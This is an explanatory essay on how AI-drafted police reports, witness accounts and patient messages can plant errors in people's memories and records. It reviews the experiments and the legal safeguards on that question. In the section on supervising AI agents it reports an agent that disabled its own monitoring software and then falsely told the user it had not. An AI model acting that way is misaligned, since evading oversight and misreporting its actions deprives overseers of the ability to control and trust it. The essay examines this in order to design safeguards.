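In medicine, the closest equivalent to Sam's task is checking a draft that will go out under one's own name. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or left out something important enough to risk harm. For each of these four, 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix the problem properly. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

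Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least four others edited it but did not deal with the error. Axon offers police departments the option of requiring officers to change a minimum share of the words in a draft. Under that requirement, those four or more doctors would have passed as careful reviewers if they had changed enough of the text.

Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts are too few for a reliable error rate. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors had no memory of treating them, and a doctor who knows a patient might spot a mistake at once. On the other hand, these doctors had only 18 messages to check, and real reviewers are often in a hurry. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots under time pressure searched for information less thoroughly and diagnosed problems less accurately.

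Feeling responsible for the report may well help reviewers catch errors. Mosier mentions that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that signing a report makes a careless reviewer more careful.

### When reading the draft changes what the reviewer knows

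Automation bias can leave memory intact. Suppose Sam signs the draft without checking it, and his supervisor then asks what the cashier told him. If he answers "She thought he had a gun", he remembers correctly but did not check the draft against his memory. If he answers "She said he had a gun", either he never retained her exact words or the draft has changed what he remembers.

More careful reading would help in the first case but not once his memory has changed, because he would then be comparing the draft with a memory that came partly from the draft. He would find that they match and could honestly say that he had checked. The ACLU of Missouri also worries that the AI account may displace details that an officer would otherwise have written down.

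The two problems can also occur together. Mosier describes what she calls *phantom memory* in simulator studies with a false fire warning. Pilots who had shut down the engine "remembered" several other indicators of a fire that had not been present, and gave them as the reason for their decision. They had probably inferred these indicators from the warning, much as Loftus and Palmer's students inferred broken glass from the word "smashed". If an investigator had asked these pilots whether they had looked for other signs of fire, they would have said that they had and that the signs were there.

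This also makes repeated review less useful than it seems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful reading gives Sam a 60% chance of catching an error. In 100 reports with one error each, he misses 40. If his memory stayed the same, a second reading would catch 24 of those and leave 16. But if half of the 40 missed errors have entered his memory by then, he can't catch those 20 and would defend them as his own recollections. He catches 12 of the other 20, so 28 errors remain. A real second reading would probably catch even fewer, since a person who overlooks a sentence once is likely to overlook it again.

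### A test with an AI-generated police report

Spearing and colleagues tested the harm from a misleading AI report and two ways of reducing it. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report of the incident that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

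The false details significantly impaired memory and influenced how people saw the incident, especially people who identified strongly with the police. The two safeguards were *active error monitoring*, which meant reading the report to find mistakes, and watching the body-camera footage. The journal article calls the safeguards "largely effective", but the abstract of the same team's conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection "partial".

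The two descriptions are compatible because both fit a safeguard that removes most of the harm. A police department would still want to know how much harm remains, and the experiment is too small to measure that precisely. If the researchers divided participants evenly among six groups, one for each combination of the two reports and three conditions (no safeguard, error monitoring and footage), each group had 72 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would then be about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the experiment could miss a modest amount of remaining harm.

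The error-monitoring result is the best evidence for human review. It suggests that people who actually compare a report with what they know mostly protect their memory as well as the record. The physicians' results don't contradict this, because those experiments tested what reviewers do without prompting. A department can tell officers to look for errors, but after 99 good drafts, Sam's hundredth may not get the attention that a participant gives to the only report in an experiment.

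The participants read about the incident rather than witnessing it, and it isn't clear whether that made errors easier or harder to catch. A summary states the facts clearly, so a contradiction may stand out more to someone who read one than to an officer who remembers a noisy, confused scene. But two texts about the same incident are easier to confuse with each other than a text is with the event itself, and Sam would also have sights and sounds to rely on.

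### A misleading report and the footage

People can watch footage and still accept a false report, even though footage seems the stronger safeguard because reading a draft can't change it. Deryn Strange, who also took part in the 2026 study, and two colleagues showed this in *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), using a real six-minute body-camera video. In the video, an officer tries to remove a drunk man from a hotel, grows frustrated and beats him with a baton until he is on the ground. The officer claimed in his written report that the man had hit him, and the researchers added a claim that the man had a knife in his pocket. The footage shows neither the blow nor the knife.

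Participants read the report, watched the footage, or did both in either order. They then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what weapon, if any, the man had. Each answer that matched the report but not the footage scored one point, so a higher score means more reliance on the false claims. The averages below combine groups that learned different things about what happened to the officer and the man afterwards.

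| What participants saw | First experiment (408 people) | Second experiment (947 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Report, then footage | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Footage, then report | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Footage only | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Almost nobody chose the false answers without reading the report. Watching the footage as well reduced the report's effect by between a third and a half, and in the first experiment it made no significant difference which came first. People who watched the beating before reading the officer's account therefore still relied on that account for about two answers in six.

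Most participants also saw little conflict between the report and the footage. In the second experiment, they rated the consistency of the two at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reviewer who finds a report broadly consistent with the footage has little reason to correct it.

Some participants may have had sensible reasons for believing the officer. A camera can miss a knife in a pocket, so the footage never directly contradicted the officer's claim about a knife. Several questions also invited people to take the officer's side, such as one about why he might have been afraid of the man. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people's inferences and not their memories. A participant might have known that no knife appeared in the video and trusted the report anyway. In that case, the results resemble automation bias, except that people deferred to a police officer instead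 of a machine.

The footage was probably more effective in the 2026 study partly because Spearing and colleagues' participants had read an accurate summary before the false report, so the footage confirmed what they already knew. In the 2017 experiments, nobody received an accurate written account, and the officer's false report offered an explanation for an otherwise baffling beating. A prosecutor who opens Sam's file is more like the 2017 participants, since she has a report and perhaps a video but no trustworthy summary to compare them with.

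Attitudes to the police also mattered in the second experiment of the 2017 study. People who identified more strongly with the police relied more on the false claims, and people who learned that the officer had lost his job and faced an assault charge relied on them slightly less. Neither study tested serving officers, who review most police reports. Officers presumably identify with the police more than the public does, so if the pattern holds for them, they may be among the easiest people to mislead.

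### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help, such as moving a program from one computer system to another. The person in charge usually doesn't watch each step. Suppose Priya, a programmer, gives an agent this job on Monday and reads its summary on Tuesday. She first learns what the agent did from the summary, so she has no earlier memory to check it against, though human review assumes she does.

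In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent doing this kind of work had removed the software monitoring it and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not" (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI had not determined whether it was following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

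A false summary can mislead a supervisor whatever its cause. If Priya's agent falsely states that it left the monitoring on, she will probably believe it. A month later something goes wrong, and she writes in the incident report that the monitoring was on throughout. At this point she has a false belief but no memory of the monitoring being on. Her colleagues may treat her statement as first-hand evidence because she was in charge. If they ask how she knows, she may say that she checked, although she only remembers reading that the agent had checked.

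Nobody seems to have run a memory experiment on people who supervise AI agents, so this last step is a guess based on studies of other people. Zindulka and colleagues' participants often forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot, but they were recalling work they had done with it, not an agent's account of what it had done alone.

Priya has an advantage over Carol and Sam because software usually leaves a log. The log can show whether the monitoring was on, as long as the agent could not switch off the logging or edit the file. She would have to read the log itself, because an AI summary of it could contain the same kind of error.

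## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Priya can check her agent's summary against a log, and Carol can check her memory against the notes she typed on the evening of the robbery, which are still on her phone. The notes don't mention a gun. She wrote them before the chatbot produced anything, so they are the best evidence of what she remembered that night, but the detective never asked whether she had written anything down.

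### Recording memory first

Under a *recall-first rule*, witnesses record what they remember before they see any AI text, recording or other account of the event. Early recall usually strengthens memory, as it did for Dando and Adam's participants. It also produces a record that later reading can't change and that anyone can compare with the witness's testimony in court.

Much of the research on early written accounts uses the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses fill in on their own. Its instructions are to think back to the scene, write down everything they remember without guessing, and sketch the layout. In experiments published in 2012, Gabbert and colleagues found that people who completed the booklet soon after an event were less likely to repeat false details they came across later.

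Early recall can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2009, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich showed people an episode of the television thriller *24* and gave half of them a memory test straight afterwards. Everyone then heard a summary with some false details. The people who had taken the early test were more likely to report the false details later. One explanation is that the test questions showed people which details mattered, so they paid more attention when the summary mentioned them. The same team reported in 2010 that early testing improved accuracy if people were also warned about the summary.

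The record the rule produces is therefore a better reason for it than any protection of memory. Even if typing her notes made Carol more susceptible to the chatbot's suggestion of a gun, the notes still wouldn't mention one.

Police departments have argued about a similar rule since officers began wearing cameras. Upturn, an American non-profit that studies technology and justice, proposes *clean reporting*, in which an officer writes a report from memory, then watches the footage and adds any corrections separately. Most large US departments have instead let officers watch the footage first.

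Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, tested how footage changes an account. They had 97 students watch a two-minute theft in a bar through a virtual-reality headset, while a simulated camera recorded it from chest height. The camera had a narrower view than the headset and didn't turn when a student looked sideways, so it missed things the student saw. A week later, half the students wrote a statement and half didn't. Half of each group then watched their own footage, and the others watched an unrelated video. The students who had already written a statement then amended it, and the rest wrote their first.

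Watching the footage made statements more complete and accurate. But when students amended an earlier statement, they deleted true details that the camera had missed as well as their own errors. If Sam noticed the cashier's hands shaking while his camera pointed at the till, he might take that detail out of his report because the footage doesn't show it. The department therefore has to keep the officer's first statement unchanged, as well as having him write it before he watches the footage.

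Supporters of letting officers watch footage before giving their account have a reasonable case. Officers under stress miss things, and footage may help them remember details they had stored but couldn't recall. This is a better argument for footage than for an AI draft, which can contain things that never happened. The Federation of American Scientists points out that when software drafts a report directly from the recording, officers have no chance to record their own experience before AI text influences it.

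Officers also worry that honest differences between their reports and the footage will make them look like liars. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025) found this worry justified in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*. In the larger of their two experiments, 1,372 Americans read a report by an officer who had shot a man in the leg, believing the man had a knife. The researchers told some participants that the footage showed a knife and others that it did not. Participants then rated their trust in the report and in the footage from 1 to 7. The averages below are approximate, calculated from the published overall means and differences.

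| What participants learned about the footage | Trust in the report | Trust in the footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A knife was visible | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| No knife was visible | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Participants who learned that no knife was visible were also more willing to charge the officer and find him guilty. People thought it more reasonable for an officer to watch footage after writing his report (6.1 out of 7) than before (4.2), but the order made no difference to how much they trusted him, even when his report differed from the video.

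This is a real drawback, though a missing knife is about the most serious discrepancy an officer could face after a shooting. Getting a shirt colour wrong would presumably do less damage. Anderson and colleagues suggest teaching the public how to interpret such differences, and a judge could explain to jurors that an honest witness's memory rarely matches a recording exactly.

The rule can't help witnesses who have already read an AI account, and a first account may also be wrong. Carol could have guessed that the man had a gun and typed "gun" that evening without a chatbot suggesting it.

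### Labels, warnings and corrections

Most chatbots display a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a similar disclaimer and more forceful measures in two experiments with 1,223 people, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading AI-generated article, which influenced their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

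The disclaimer had no measurable effect. The team also tried an *inoculation*, a message before the article meant to lower people's trust in AI-generated information. It lowered their trust in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. *Debunking*, or correcting the false content afterwards, did reduce it, but only the combination of inoculation and debunking removed it entirely.

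A likely reason is that people can distrust a source and still find a particular sentence plausible. Carol may know that chatbots make things up, but that gives her no reason to single out the gun as false when the hoodie, the shouting and the stolen money in the same paragraph are all correct.

Spearing and colleagues measured reasoning in these experiments, so the results don't show how well debunking would protect an eyewitness's memory. Debunking is also harder to use with a witness, because someone has to know which detail is false. A scientist can correct a misleading article about a health risk, but correcting the gun in Carol's account would take footage of the man's hand or some other evidence of what he was holding. A detective who had that evidence would have little need for her testimony on that point.

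A warning requires less knowledge, because the detective can tell a witness that something she read may be wrong without saying what. In 2014 Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay pooled 25 studies of warnings given after the misinformation. On average, the warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its size. The misleading description in the skis-and-shovel experiment lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so an average warning would have reduced that loss to about seven points or less.

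These warnings seem to work much as source tests do, by making people think about where a detail came from. They therefore help most when people still remember enough to work that out. A warning may help Carol less by the time the detective visits, because she has had ten days to forget.

Warnings can also lead a witness to reject true details. Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst reported in 2007 that people who had received a warning became less willing to accept accurate details from the later account, an effect they called "tainted truth". If the detective warned Carol about the chatbot, she might retract what she said about the car door as well as the gun, even though the car door was in her original notes.

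Even a correction that names the false detail may not undo its influence on how people reason. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many recalled the correction but still used the paint or the gas to explain the thick smoke.

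Psychologists offer two main explanations. People may recall the false detail without recalling the correction at that moment, or the correction may leave a gap in their understanding of the event, and they prefer a discredited cause to none. The second explanation fits the finding that corrections work better when they supply another cause. A prosecutor who learns that the robber had no gun may still assume that the cashier gave in because of one. She would probably reason better if she learned that he was holding a phone in his pocket and had told the cashier it was a gun.

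### How a chatbot should talk to a witness

Developers could reduce the need for warnings by designing chatbots that are less likely to introduce or confirm false details. The easiest change is to ask open questions, such as "What could you see of his hands?", instead of questions like "Which pocket was the gun in?", which implies to Carol that there was a gun. The chatbot should then accept her answer without praising it, since confirming feedback increased false memories in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment. ChatCharlie shows that a chatbot can question witnesses neutrally and still improve what they remember.

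ChatCharlie worked from a fixed list of questions, though, and a language model may be harder to keep neutral. Zhou and colleagues' guided version of GPT-4 did not improve memory scores over the ordinary version, and one participant took its silence as agreement. A chatbot could try to prevent this misunderstanding by stating at the start that it did not witness the event and cannot tell whether any answer is right, but nobody seems to have tested whether such a statement helps.

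Hedged wording from a chatbot, such as "possibly a gun", would suit someone looking up a fact but offers a witness little protection. Carol could still picture the gun, and ten days later she might remember it and forget the "possibly". The chatbot should keep "hand in pocket" as she wrote it, or leave a marked blank, as Draft One does when information is missing from the audio.

Links to the original notes are more promising. Suppose Carol can tap any phrase in the tidied paragraph to see the note it came from. Tapping "grey hoodie" shows "grey hoodie", but tapping "a gun in his pocket" shows "hand in pocket". She can see the difference even if she has begun to picture a gun, because she only has to compare two texts.

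Links help only if people use them, and research on automation bias suggests that many won't. A language model could also attach the wrong note to a phrase. Simpler software could highlight every noun in the new paragraph that is missing from the notes, so Carol would see "gun" marked without tapping anything. It would sometimes mark harmless changes, such as "money" becoming "cash", but in a paragraph this short she could check them all in a few seconds.

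A general-purpose chatbot may not detect that a user is a witness. Many people who ask for help with rough notes want livelier text and would find a page of highlights annoying. But a note about a man taking money from a till is a fairly strong clue that the user is a witness, and a developer could train a model to stop embellishing when notes contain such clues.

### Keeping drafts and disclosing AI use

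Even after a person signs a text containing an error that survived all this, someone else can still find the error if the organisation has kept the right material. California's Senate Bill 524 (SB 524), which took effect in January 2026, requires police departments to keep some of this material. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, as reported in Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

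Under the law, a report that an officer writes fully or partly with AI must name the AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." According to the law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), this disclosure must appear on every page, though EFF says it may appear in the body of the text instead. The officer must sign the report to verify its facts. Departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report and maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI system and which recordings it drew on.

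An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". Keeping it lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. If the signed report mentions a gun and the first draft doesn't, that detail was added during editing. If both mention it, the lawyer needs the recording to check whether anyone at the scene mentioned a gun. An audit trail that names the recording doesn't help once the department has deleted the recording.

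Under a late amendment, an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement. This makes sense psychologically, because the draft records what the model produced, and a court can't learn from it what Sam remembered. But the law doesn't require Sam to record his own memory before he reads the draft, so a court may have no record of what he remembered before reading it.

Utah passed a narrower law than California's, S.B. 180, earlier in 2025, although Police1 describes California as the first state to require disclosure. Utah requires AI-assisted police reports to include a disclaimer and requires the author to certify that they have been checked for accuracy. It does not require departments to keep the first draft, which is probably the more useful safeguard. A disclaimer is mainly a warning to readers, and the experiments on labels suggest that such warnings achieve little on their own. EFF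 calls California's law "a good first step" and thinks lawmakers may eventually need to prohibit AI-written police reports.

Prompts can reveal as much as drafts. In *R v Gibson*, the English Court of Appeal discovered in September 2026 that a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim personal statement, the document in which a victim tells the sentencing judge how the crime affected them. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's prompt. The officer had uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure "the highest sentence".

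The statement drew on things the victim had really said, so a judge who saw only the statement might not have suspected anything. This was deliberate exaggeration by a person, not confabulation, but a saved prompt would help with both problems and would also have helped the judges in *R v FGD*.

Retained material is useful only if someone reviews it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests regular audits and notes that police in Boulder tried comparing AI-assisted reports with footage every month. An auditor who read only the reports would miss many errors. In exercises at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers correcting prewritten reports overlooked many planted errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

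### What courts ask of witnesses

Since 3 February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, has prohibited the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23 also requires each document to state that AI did not generate it. Before the note took effect, Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*, reported that lawyers who break the rule could be in contempt of court and lose the evidence. The state's District Court also adopted the note from 3 February 2025, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* extended it to all proceedings there, including minor criminal cases, from 12 January 2026.

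The ban covers how the statement is written, but not everything a witness might read beforehand. Lawyers may still use AI to prepare chronologies and summarise transcripts, according to Mondaq. A lawyer could show a witness an AI-generated chronology containing a false detail, take down the witness's own words an hour later, and truthfully state that AI generated none of them.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, considered a similar rule in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It proposed that lawyers who prepare a witness statement for trial should declare that they have not used AI to generate its content, which would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said. Under that definition, Carol's tidied paragraph would have been a problem even without the gun. The Council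 also recognised that AI-prepared statements could mislead a court if nobody has to keep notes or audio of the witness interview.

The final report, published in October, recommends requiring witnesses of fact themselves to declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The declaration would not bar any particular tool (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026). The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would still have to adopt these recommendations, and they wouldn't apply to criminal cases such as a robbery trial.

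The working group told Legal Futures' readers that it chose this wording to focus on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". That is fair to people who only want help with spelling, dictation or translation. But it asks witnesses a question that source misattribution can prevent them from answering correctly. Carol knows that she used a chatbot but not that the gun in her account came from it, so she could sign the declaration honestly, and the other side would then have less reason to ask about AI.

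Carol could more reliably answer a question about use, such as "Have you written about these events with an AI tool, or discussed them with one, and do you still have the conversation?" Many witnesses would say yes, and most of their conversations would be harmless. Lawyers would have to spend time reading them, and witnesses would lose some privacy. But a lawyer with the conversation can check whether it mentions the gun, rather than having only Carol's declaration, which depends on her memory of where that detail came from.

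### A protocol for one witness

Suppose the police, the chatbot's developer and the court had all adopted these safeguards before the robbery. The table follows Carol's case step by step and shows where each safeguard is meant to stop an AI error from reaching the court record.

| When | What happens | Link it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the petrol station | Sam asks Carol to write down everything she remembers, without guessing. He photographs the page before she leaves. | The person remembers or believes the error |
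| Before she goes home | He asks her not to read other accounts of the robbery, and to save the conversation if she uses a chatbot. | The person meets the error |
| The next morning | The chatbot tidies her notes without adding details or asking leading questions. | The AI system errs |
| When she reads the result | The software highlights any word that has no source in her notes. | The person accepts the error |
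| At the interview | The detective asks for her own account before she rereads anything. He then asks about AI use, warns her that some details may have come from it, and asks whether she saw, heard, read or inferred each important detail. | The person reports the error |
| When she signs | The detective attaches her first account, the chatbot conversation and a recording of the interview. | The report enters a record |

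Sam's photograph also gives the court something to compare with Carol's signed statement. The order of the detective's questions matters too, because if he began with the warning, Carol might hold back true details such as the car door, and he would have no record of what she would have said without it.

Now suppose the chatbot adds the gun anyway and Carol ignores the highlighting. At the interview she says the man had a gun, and when the detective asks how she knows, she says she saw it. The detective finds that she wrote "hand in pocket" in her account at the petrol station, and that the gun first appears in the chatbot's paragraph from the next morning.

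He still can't rule out a gun, because Carol might have seen one and forgotten to write it down. So he leaves her answer in the statement, adds when and where the gun was first mentioned, and sends an officer to collect the shop's security footage before the system records over it.
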